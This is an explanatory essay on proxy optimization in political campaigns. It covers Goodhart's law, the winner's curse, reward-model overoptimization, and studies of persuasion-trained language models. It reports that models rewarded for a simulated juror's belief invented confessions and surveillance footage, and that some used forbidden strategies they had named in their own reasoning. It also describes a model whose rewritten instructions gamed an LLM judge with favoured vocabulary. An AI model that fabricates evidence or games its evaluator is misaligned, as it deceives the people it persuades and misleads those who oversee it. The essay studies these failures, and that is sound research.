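A platform can observe the same people every day, and it has its own data on the long-term metric. It can also withhold a change from a random group for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how researchers used a group that Facebook had set aside in this way for a nine-year experiment. A similar experiment in politics would span four or five federal elections. Most campaigns close after one election. A national party lasts longer, but its candidates, issues and opponents keep changing.

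Those changes matter because surrogates generally work only among experiments of the same kind. The workshop participants warned that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading in a test of ranking. Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments suggest that a mayoral primary and a general election for the Senate may be just as different.

A campaign also has no autosurrogate. Netflix can count viewing in the first two weeks because viewing happens every day, but a vote is a single event with no early portion to measure. Sigerson and colleagues note that autosurrogates can perform poorly for infrequent, one-time events such as travel bookings, for which companies have to rely on other signs of intent. Votes are even rarer than bookings, and a campaign, unlike a travel company, doesn't find out what each person chose.

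The closest thing to an early measurement of votes is a survey asking people how they plan to vote. Their answers concern the same choice, but a stated plan isn't part of the final count. The Netflix result therefore can't show that a survey taken two days after an ad would lead to the right decision 95% of the time. Campaigns also want to know which of several ads is best, which is a harder question than whether to launch something. The best ad can change even if every ad continues to help.

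Effects also tend to change differently over time in platform experiments and political campaigns. Most of the platform experiments tested a lasting change that people encountered repeatedly, so its effects had time to build. The effects of a political ad usually fade once it stops running. The main risk in a platform test is therefore that an early result understates the later effect, while in a campaign it more often overstates it. If a six-point gain shrinks to nothing before election day, the campaign has wasted the money it spent, even though the effect never reversed sign.

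#### How far the parallel with content quality holds

Political messages most resemble the area in which reversals are most common. Many participants at an earlier industry workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some reported that this conflict was stronger for political and health content. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher based on predicted comments and shares. An optimizer that scores political messages by engagement is therefore likely to favor low-quality ones at first, as the platforms' systems did.

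It is less certain whether this later loses the campaign votes. On platforms, the early gain disappeared because people kept seeing low-quality material, learned what to expect and could go elsewhere. The same conditions hold for a campaign's email or text list, where supporters may get several appeals a week and can stop reading or unsubscribe. Alarming subject lines that raise more money in March may therefore leave the campaign with fewer supporters it can reach in October.

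A campaign could measure this with Google's method. For three months, it would send frequent appeals to one random group and occasional appeals to another, then send both the same email and compare donations. It would need to count people who had unsubscribed as giving nothing, because leaving them out would hide part of the damage. Donations and unsubscribes arrive throughout the race, so the campaign wouldn't have to wait for votes to see the result.

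The parallel is much weaker for an ad aimed at undecided voters, who may see it only a few times and have no subscription to cancel. An annoyed Bing user can easily switch to Google, but a voter who dislikes one candidate's ads may dislike the other candidate more. There may also be too little time for a reversal. In the Bing experiment, the decline took almost two weeks to become clear, and YouTube's recovery took between three weeks and three months. If a misleading ad first runs ten days before the election, any loss of trust may come too late to affect the result. The early signal could then correctly predict the ad's effect on this election, even if the ad harms the candidate's reputation or makes people trust political ads less in general.

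In an election, an opponent can also reverse an early gain by responding, and these platform tests had no such opponent. A false claim can draw a rebuttal within days, much sooner than users tire of a bad feed. The platform experiments measured whether people kept using a service, so they can't show how often such rebuttals reverse an early gain. When platforms have measured broader attitudes, such as political polarization, large changes to ranking have typically moved them by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

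## How selection and training pull a proxy away from its target

A proxy can follow votes closely until a campaign starts using it to choose messages. The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Later writers restated Goodhart's law as the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

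The slogan doesn't explain why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four causes:

- Regressional: the optimizer picks the message with the highest score, and the highest score is partly luck.
- Extremal: the optimizer reaches messages so unusual that the old relation between the proxy and the outcome no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimizer raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the outcome.
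- Adversarial: other people, such as opponents or contractors, pursue aims of their own and break the relation.

The causes need different remedies. A bigger test, for example, reduces the role of luck but doesn't help when a message wins clicks without winning votes.

### Picking the winner also picks luck

The campaign in the earlier example shows each of its 20 ads to 1,000 people and asks whether they support the candidate. With support near 50%, each ad's result has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. If the ads' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the 2020 presidential race, the results will have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 1.58²), or 1.61 points.

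The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning ad will therefore look 1.87 × 1.61, or 3.0, points better than the average ad. The share of this lead that is real equals the reliability of the test:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

Here the reliability is 0.09 / (0.09 + 2.50), or 3.5%, so the winner is really only about 0.1 points better than average. If true effects vary by 1.5 points instead, the reliability is 47%. The winner then looks 4.1 points better than average and is really 1.9 points better. (The published figure for the 2018 downballot ads was 1.5, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4, which gives 3.9 and 1.7.)

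Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bid averaged $10.01. With more bidders, the most optimistic guess is further from the truth. According to the same review, bidders earned some profit when three or four competed but lost money when six or seven did.

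Language models create this situation for campaigns by making new ads almost free, while survey respondents to test them still cost money. Suppose a campaign can afford 20,000 respondents and divides them equally among its ads, whose true effects vary by 0.5 points.

| Ads tested | People per ad | Winner's apparent lead over the average ad | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 1.1 points | 0.31 points |
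| 20 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.28 points |
| 100 | 200 | 9.0 points | 0.18 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 36 points | 0.07 points |

A campaign would have done better with five ads, but if it took these results at face value, it would conclude that mass-producing ads had made it far more persuasive.

This kind of error is the easiest to correct. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which option the experimenter picks, not on the estimate for it. If every ad was shown to the same number of viewers, the top scorer is still the best bet, and the campaign only has to multiply that ad's lead by the reliability to get a realistic forecast.

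The correction can change which ad the campaign should choose when the tests differ in size, as they do under a multi-armed bandit. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One ad leads the average by 6 points after 100 viewers, and another leads by 2 points after 10,000. The reliabilities are 8% and 90%, so the best estimates of their real leads are 0.5 and 1.8 points. The campaign should run the second ad.

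### Why rare, large errors are worse

If scoring errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the ads' true effects, a higher score always means a better ad on average. This can stop being true if the errors are occasionally very large.

Suppose a reward model scores drafts whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and its errors have the same standard deviation. Suppose also that one draft in 1,000 contains a phrase that the model overrates by 10 points. The table shows how much better than average the top-scoring draft really is.

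| Drafts scored | Real lead with ordinary errors only | Real lead when 1 draft in 1,000 has the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 points | 0.65 points |
| 100 | 0.89 points | 0.80 points |
| 1,000 | 1.15 points | 0.48 points |
| 10,000 | 1.36 points | 0.53 points |

Among 20 drafts, the phrase almost never appears. Among 1,000, at least one draft has it 63% of the time, and a draft with the phrase will then almost certainly win, although it is no more persuasive than average. Among 10,000, about ten drafts have the phrase, and the optimizer picks the highest-scoring of those ten, so the result improves slightly.

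The campaign would have trouble noticing this flaw beforehand. Across all drafts, the phrase lowers the correlation between scores and true effects only from 0.71 to 0.65. Even if the campaign checked 300 random drafts against a perfect measure of persuasion, there would be a 74% chance that none contained the phrase.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes scores that are the sum of true value and an independent error. It proves that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the selected options approaches that of a random option as the score required for selection rises. This happens because extremely high scores nearly always result from huge errors. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper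 bound, selecting for higher scores can raise average true value without limit.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one Meta used with AdLlama, doesn't solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues showed that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward by producing an extremely overrated text on rare occasions. The penalty stays close to zero because the model behaves like the starting model the rest of the time.

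It is unclear how often real reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, and the scores mostly looked close to a bell curve, though one test was ambiguous. That is mildly reassuring, but they looked at scores rather than errors, and they think the errors are probably not independent of true value.

Dependence between the goal and the proxy's error can do damage even without heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which overoptimizing is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form, in which the proxy hardly distinguishes better from worse among the top scorers, but the goal keeps improving as the score rises. They prove this happens when the goal and the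 error both follow bell curves, even if the two are related, provided the goal varies more than the error.

Message tests can easily violate that last condition, because ads differ little in their true effects. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and errors a standard deviation of 1 point. If the correlation between them is −0.6, because the most overrated ads are also the most irritating, each extra point of score goes with a loss of about 0.08 points of real persuasion, so optimizing for the score does harm from the start.

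### Messages unlike any in the data

An optimizer can also go wrong when its proxy has been accurate for every message so far. Suppose a campaign's chatbot conversations have contained between 0 and 10 factual claims, and x claims move opinion by 0.3x − 0.005x² points. A straight line of 0.25 points per claim fits these conversations with an error of at most 0.13 points. An optimizer that uses this line as its proxy will keep adding claims, even though the true gain peaks at 30 claims. At 60 claims the line predicts a gain of 15 points, but the true gain is zero because the voter is confused or has stopped reading.

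To correct this error, the campaign needs data on messages like the ones its optimizer is about to send. More conversations of the usual kind would only confirm that the line fits between 0 and 10. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that behavior can change sharply at the extremes, which makes the change harder to anticipate than the effect of noise.

Training a language model against a reward model is an efficient way to reach such extremes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it compare pairs of texts and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimized texts for the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the large model.

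They tried best-of-n selection, in which the reward model picks one of n texts, and reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score at first rose and later fell, while the smaller model's score continued to rise. If d is the square root of KL, the measure of how far the output has moved from the starting model's, the large model's score R followed these curves:

- best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
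- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode, and both depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, choosing among 12 texts gains 0.69, choosing among about 150 gains the maximum of 0.80, and choosing among 10,000 gains 0.65. If a persuasion reward model had similar constants, the 12 candidate replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would be well below the number at which gains peak, but nobody has measured such a curve for persuasion.

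Gao and colleagues proposed the formula for best-of-n after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They argue that bell-curve noise alone would slow the gains but not cause the decline, which they attribute mostly to the extremal kind of failure. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true only up to a point.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so a campaign with a few hundred survey results may have too little data to train a useful one. A larger language model did not overoptimize noticeably more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

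### What later work changed

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true quality can change as methods such as best-of-n optimize a proxy more strongly. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The 2022 experiments showed the second pattern, which became the standard picture of overoptimization. The paper calls the peak of that curve the hacking threshold.

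The curve can turn more than once, contrary to their theorem, which allows only one turn whatever the relation between score and quality. In the example of the overrated phrase, the real lead rises until somewhere past 100 drafts, falls, and is rising again by 10,000. A campaign that sees quality improve between two large values of n therefore cannot rule out a higher peak at a smaller n.

The 2022 formulas also don't say how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. If the true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

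σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL that the operator allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With little data, extra optimization can't raise it, and with little optimization, neither can extra data.

If a reward model is trained on 1,000 comparisons and only 1% of the responses in its data are relevant to a new campaign issue, the second term is log 21, or about 3.0. Best-of-n reaches a KL of 3.0 at about 56 candidates, so writing more than that can't raise the limit. Even if every response were relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the limit by only 38%.

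Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, but one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people, so neither paper can show how far people's stated preferences differ from what they later do.

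Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback can delay the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final result, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. However, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that when the reward model learned only from numerical scores, each update corrected it, but the language model always overoptimized again within 200 training steps.

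### Raising the score without changing the outcome

A platform can raise its seven-day return rate by sending notifications every seven days, as in the workshop's example, without improving long-term retention. This doesn't require luck or extreme messages. Suppose that in the platform's past experiments, each 1% gain in users returning on day 7 came with a 0.5% gain on day 60, because the changes had made the app better. If the notifications bring back 4% more users on day 7, that ratio predicts a 2% gain on day 60. But the notifications don't improve the app, and day 60 falls between two of them, so there may be no gain.

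Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming". In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, it is causal Goodhart by metric manipulation, in which someone sets the metric directly without changing its usual causes. They note that this can happen even if the operator understood the original relation perfectly, because the operator's action changes that relation.

A texting campaign could easily do the same. Suppose people who wrote friendly replies to last year's texts were much more likely to vote for the candidate, so the software counts each friendly reply as a fraction of a vote. The software then starts ending texts with "Reply YES if you want lower grocery bills", which triples the number of friendly replies. The score triples even though no one has changed their mind, because nearly everyone wants lower grocery bills, including people who will vote for the opponent.

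*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which one language model judged another's explanations of the defects it found. An automated change to the explaining model's instructions raised its pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions made it use vocabulary the judge scored highly, but it became no more precise at identifying defects. A persuasion model trained against a simulated voter could raise its score in the same way, by learning which phrases the simulator rates as convincing.

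A larger sample wouldn't reveal this kind of error. The texting campaign would discover its mistake only by measuring something closer to votes, for example by surveying people who had been randomly assigned to get the text or not.

### When audiences and opponents change

A proxy can also stop predicting votes when the people it measures change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments over-represent a platform's most active users, and that new users arrive after the experiment ends. Campaigns face a similar shift as election day approaches and less interested voters begin to pay attention.

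Suppose an ad raises support by 2 points among people who follow politics closely and lowers it by 1 point among everyone else. In June, 80% of the people who see the ad follow politics closely, and the average effect is a gain of 1.4 points. In October, only 30% do, and the average is a loss of 0.1 points, even though neither group's reaction has changed. People's reactions can also change, as when Google's users learned to ignore poor ads, or when the features of successful ads in 2018 no longer predicted success in 2020.

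Manheim and Garrabrant would not call most of these changes Goodhart effects, since they use that term for cases in which optimization causes the relation between proxy and target to collapse. If the audience has changed for reasons unrelated to the optimization, optimizing less won't help, and the campaign needs newer data.

An opponent's response often depends on what the optimizer does. Suppose an attack ad gains 2 points in a survey and an ad about a hospital gains 1. The campaign spends its budget on the attack, and the opponent answers with an ad that removes three quarters of the effect. The attack now gains 0.5 points, less than the hospital ad gained in the survey. The survey was accurate when the campaign ran it, because the opponent had no reason to answer an attack that had only been tested.

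People who work for the campaign can also break the relation between the proxy and its target. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras for the reward. A campaign that pays a canvassing firm for each voter it persuades gives the firm a reason to visit people who already support the candidate and record them as converts. If the campaign then trains its optimizer on those records, the optimizer will learn to find more existing supporters.

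### When more optimization still helps

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to lead to a decline. In the simplest case, which Wahi gives, a score is too high by the same amount for every message, so it still ranks them correctly and even strong selection picks the best one. Independent bell-curve errors are nearly as harmless. In the example with 20 ads, the winner's lead was mostly luck, but the winner was still better than a random ad.

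Small improvements of this kind can win many votes for a campaign that buys enough airtime. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, a Senate campaign with $1 million for media gained 1,581 extra votes by testing its ads, and one with $5 million gained 15,197. At the assumed price of $200 per vote, these campaigns would have won 5,000 and 25,000 votes without testing, so testing added 32% and 61%. The simulations account for the cost of the tests and for the fact that some ads test best partly by luck. But they assume that all ads lose the same share of their effect outside the survey, which leaves out the other three causes of drift.

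Optimizing a proxy harder can also produce good outcomes, up to a point. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed, flawed objective in a complex environment tends toward catastrophe. But they also find that limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, and that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign.

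It is hard for a campaign to know how much to optimize its proxy. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used a second model to tell when true quality had peaked, because the score they were optimizing kept rising. A campaign that watches only its own proxy sees the same steady improvement before and after the peak.

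## What campaigns and models came to do when rewarded by proxies

Optimizing for a proxy can make messages less accurate, less effective at winning votes, or both. Suppose a campaign falsely claims that its opponent voted to close a hospital, and a survey finds that the claim wins support. The claim may win the campaign 200 votes if nobody corrects it before election day, but lose it 100 if the local newspaper does. The claim is false in both cases, but the survey result is misleading about votes only in the second. Similarly, the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained was a good guide to opinion but a bad guide to accuracy.

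### Parties and politicians on social media

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to get people to interact more with friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the points system the company used to measure its success. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other.

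Without the multipliers, a party's post about a hospital earns 360 points if it gets 300 likes and 2 long comments. A post attacking an opponent earns 660 if it gets 60 likes and 20 long comments, even if half of the comments come from people who are angry with the party. In 2018, a similar post by the publisher BuzzFeed drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for writing it.

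In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, but "you use what works."

This is good evidence of what the parties believed, but a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame Facebook. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because the researchers didn't name the party. The best outside check is an analysis of Polish parties' posts by Dominik Batorski, a founder of a social media analytics firm, described in a Washington Post article reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018. But Civic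 Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018.

The evidence that the new ranking made Polish parties in general more negative is weak, although Batorski studied only official pages and much of the political fighting happens elsewhere. There is better evidence that negative posts spread further and that parties noticed. Facebook could have learned more by introducing the ranking in some countries before others and comparing what parties posted.

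Research on the US has the same limitation. From the fall of 2018, local Republican parties got more engagement on Facebook but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

It is also unclear whether parties lost votes by adapting. Poland's far-right Confederation had 664,000 Facebook followers by 2021, more than any other Polish party, but had won only 7% of the vote in 2019, so followers were a poor measure of its support. Yet the party was less than a year old at that election and hadn't expected to enter parliament. The head of its social media team gave Facebook about 70% of the credit for the result. A party may also need engagement to be seen. The left-wing party Razem told the Post that without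 "blood" in a post, even most of its own voters would never see it. For such a party, attacking opponents could be a sensible way to win votes.

Negative posts aren't necessarily false, and none of this research measured whether the parties became less truthful. But there is some evidence that the ranking helped false posts spread. It favored posts that Facebook expected people to reshare in long chains. In early tests, weakening this feature for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020.

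Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) have stronger evidence that feedback changed how individual politicians behaved. They used an AI classifier to rate all 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress had posted since 2009, and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets. Politicians who got more of this feedback for uncivil tweets went on to post more of them.

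The British Psychological Society reports that members of Congress didn't become similarly uncivil on the floor of the House. If American politics had simply become angrier, their speeches should have shown it too. But House rules forbid personal insults in debate, so speeches may be a poor comparison. Politicians who got many likes may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

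In this case the proxy probably diverged from public approval. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, told Newswise that uncivil tweets probably get many likes because retweets spread them to more people, and that the average person likely views them much more negatively. Another researcher, Matthew Feinberg, wrote for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that incivility catches people's attention but leaves them wanting to hear less from the politician. Neither finding is about votes, and an uncivil tweet can still be accurate.

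### Fundraising emails

Campaigns often use manipulative tactics to get people to open their emails. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, examined more than 300,000 emails from the 2020 US election cycle and measured six such tactics. Three deceive people directly, such as starting a subject line with "Re:" when the recipient never wrote to the campaign. The median active sender used these in 5% of its emails. The other three, which include sensational subject lines and urgent deadlines, rely on curiosity or pressure, and the median sender used them in 37%.

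The numbers measure how common the tactics were but don't explain why campaigns adopted them. Mathur and colleagues found that senders refined the tactics through A/B tests. Only the campaigns saw the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the manipulative versions performed better. Campaigns could also have copied the tactics from each other. Blue State, an agency that runs email programs for campaigns, wrote after the election that such emails are often deliberate and that testing guides the decisions. This supports the view that optimization spread the tactics, but Blue State sells optimization and may have an interest in emphasizing its role.

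A false "Re:" is misleading whether or not it helps the campaign. The email study didn't measure donations or votes, so it can't show whether such tricks also lose votes.

### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

Researchers can establish cause more easily with language models, because they can save a copy of a model before training and compare it with the trained version. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made this comparison on the Old Bailey trials that Cheng and colleagues had used to simulate jurors. They chose trials because each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, which let them check whether a model had invented facts. This is hard to do in an open debate.

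The model being trained played the prosecutor. It saw the evidence and made three arguments for conviction, and a second language model played the juror. After each argument, the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was

final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score,

where the format score only checked that the prosecutor had laid out its answer correctly. Nothing in the formula depended on whether the arguments were true, although the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest.

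The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. Some jurors were neutral and began at 50%, while stubborn jurors began at 10% and had instructions to demand overwhelming evidence.

With a stubborn juror, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. A juror who starts at 10% can move by at most 0.9, so both models came close to the maximum. But fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game against stubborn jurors contained at least one, compared with 73% of games against neutral jurors for the 4B model. The trained models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, house selling and nutrition advice.

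In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4B model told the juror about a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the Old Bailey trials in the collection date from 1913 or earlier.

#### Why honest arguments also scored well

Wei and colleagues then asked which tactics the reward favored. They studied 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 as misaligned. Some of these distort the facts, such as giving false information or misrepresenting real evidence. Others are coercive, such as telling the juror what to believe. Across 8,800 games, they measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the case.

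False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations with changes in the juror's belief. Logical appeals and anchoring (giving the juror an early piece of information as a reference point) also correlated with larger changes. A simulated juror can respond to a sound argument from real evidence as well as to an invented confession. Both earned the same reward, so training could favor whichever was easier to find. The models may also have run out of real evidence.

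These are correlations, so they can't show that any one strategy caused the juror to change its mind. The "aligned" strategies aren't always admirable, since the 31 permitted ones include time pressure and appeals to fear or guilt.

#### Deception and failure to notice

Wei and colleagues call a model's false claim deception if the model can recognize it as false, and hallucination if the model accepts it as part of the evidence. To tell these apart, they collected fabricated claims from versions of each model saved at steps 0, 50 and 100, then asked each version whether the claims were true. They asked this sometimes outside the trial and sometimes in the middle of the argument, as a question from the judge that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully.

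The models recognized some of the fabrications but accepted others as true. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognize, but the later versions were worse at recognizing them. All versions made more mistakes in the middle of the trial than outside it. This suggests a mixture of deception and hallucination, though the test can't fully separate them. A model trained to argue for conviction may call a useful claim true because of that training, even if it would answer differently in another setting.

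Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognize fabrications. The models became almost perfect at this, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed, which suggests that hallucination was not the main problem.

#### What prompts, clean examples and penalties achieved

The researchers also tried three more direct remedies. They listed the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt. They trained models on 614 games without misaligned strategies before reinforcement learning. They also subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned strategy that an automated judge found in a game. All the remedies in the table include the longer prompt.

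| Remedy | When measured | Change in misaligned strategies per game, 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt only | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Clean examples from the model itself | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Penalty | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Penalty and GPT-5.4-mini examples | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

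Without a penalty, the prompt and the clean examples helped less as training went on. In some transcripts, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but used them in its argument anyway.

The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what the training rewarded, but it also made the models less persuasive. With the penalty alone, the change in the juror's belief grew by 27% for the 4B model and 26% for the 8B model. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini examples raised these gains to 31% and 49%. With no penalty and the original prompt, the gains were about 76% and 132%.

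The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly in part because of its design. The judge recorded only whether a strategy appeared in a game, so a prosecutor lost 0.3 for its first fabricated claim and nothing for the next five. A penalty for each false claim might have worked better, but Wei and colleagues didn't test one.

#### How far to trust the result

The language model that played the juror, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, was also the judge that counted misaligned strategies. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them, but they could see the verdicts first, which may have made them more likely to agree. The 30 games came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, so nobody checked the judge on the models rewarded only for belief, which fabricated most. An error large enough to explain a sixfold increase seems unlikely, but the exact counts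 are less certain than the 95% agreement suggests.

Another problem is that the same judge is used for the penalty and the evaluation, so a prosecutor could lower its count by learning which wording the judge overlooks. The human check gives some reassurance because it included penalized models, but it was small.

The proxy clearly departed from the truth, but no person heard the arguments, so it is unknown whether it also departed from real persuasion. The simulated juror couldn't see the case file, and its instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true, which made lying unusually effective. Voters have no such guarantee, and they also hear from the other side. A human juror would be unlikely to believe in the surveillance video, so some of the gain from 0.49 to 0.86 would probably disappear with people.

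### Simulated elections

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested something closer to a political campaign. They gave language models the biographies of real congressional candidates and asked for a one-paragraph speech that was compelling but faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty voters, who each read two speeches and chose between them. The researchers ran similar tests with sales pitches and social media posts.

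The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two speeches for the same candidate and trains only on the one that most voters prefer. The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict voters' comments on the speeches. The comments can show, for example, that voters liked the opening of a speech they otherwise disliked, which the vote alone can't show.

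The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the two figures come from different models. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points, while Qwen with rejection fine-tuning produced 22.3% more disinformation and gained only 2.4 points. The table lists each vote gain beside the disinformation change for the same model and training method. Vote gains are in percentage points above the 50% that a tie with the untrained model would give, and disinformation is the relative change in the share of speeches flagged.

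| Model and method | Votes, character audience | Disinformation | Votes, demographic audience | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.4 | +22.3% | +4.0 | −12.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +3.0 | +26.8% | +4.9 | +7.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +4.2 | +26.2% | +5.5 | +2.0% |
| Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | +26.2% | +7.1 | +2.0% |

The main results come from the character audience, whose members had short biographies. The paper's examples are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou instead described voters by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the models won more votes after training, but disinformation didn't increase on average.

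The percentages also make the increases look larger than they were. Qwen's 22.3% increase was from 5.7% of speeches to 7.0%, or about 13 more speeches out of 1,024. If the speeches are independent, a difference of this size has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so none of the four increases with the character audience is distinguishable from zero on its own. The paper reports mostly smaller errors, but they measure only how much the result changed when the judge reread the speeches.

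That judge was GPT-4o, and it checked only for numbers that weren't in the candidate's biography. It would therefore flag a true statistic that the model had learned elsewhere and miss an invented endorsement. People checked 20 of its verdicts and agreed with 18. They found no false alarms among ten clean speeches, but there would be a 60% chance of that result even if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of all clean speeches. So few speeches were flagged in total that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, most of the flags would be mistakes. If the error rate was the same before and after training, it couldn't create an increase, but it would make the true amount of disinformation very uncertain.

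Populist language rose more consistently, with both models, both methods and both audiences. The increase averaged 9.8% with the character audience and 19.3% with the demographic one. A typical change was from praising a candidate as a defender of the Constitution to attacking the "radical progressive left" for assaulting it. El and Zou count such language as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues and divides people. But it isn't necessarily false, and it may attract or repel real voters.

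On disinformation, then, the experiment is weak evidence that the speeches departed from the truth. It can't show that they departed from what wins votes, because no real person read them. El and Zou did test sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version 56% of the time, about as often as the simulated customers had. This is some evidence that simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones, but the 925 choices came from only 38 people, and buying headphones isn't much like choosing a member of Congress.

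### Models rewarded for approval

A campaign could also train its chatbot on whether voters like its answers. Approval is easy to collect, since a user only has to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the likely consequences. They had language models play the users and trained a small Llama model over several rounds, each time on the conversations that the users had rated especially well or badly.

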